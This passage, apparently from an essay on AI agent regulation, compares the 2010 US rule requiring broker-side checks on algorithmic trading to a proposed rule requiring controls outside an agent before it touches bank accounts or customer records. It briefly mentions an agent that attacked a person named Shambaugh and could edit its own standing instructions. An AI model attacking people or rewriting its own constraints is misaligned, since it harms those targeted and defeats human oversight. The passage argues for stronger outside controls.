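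American regulators faced a similar choice in 2010. They allowed algorithmic trading to continue but banned trading without a check between the customer and the exchange, and made the broker responsible for that check. A comparable rule for agents would forbid anyone to connect an agent to a bank account or a company's customer records unless a control outside the agent could stop it. The standing instructions of the agent that attacked Shambaugh would not count as such a control, because the agent could edit them.
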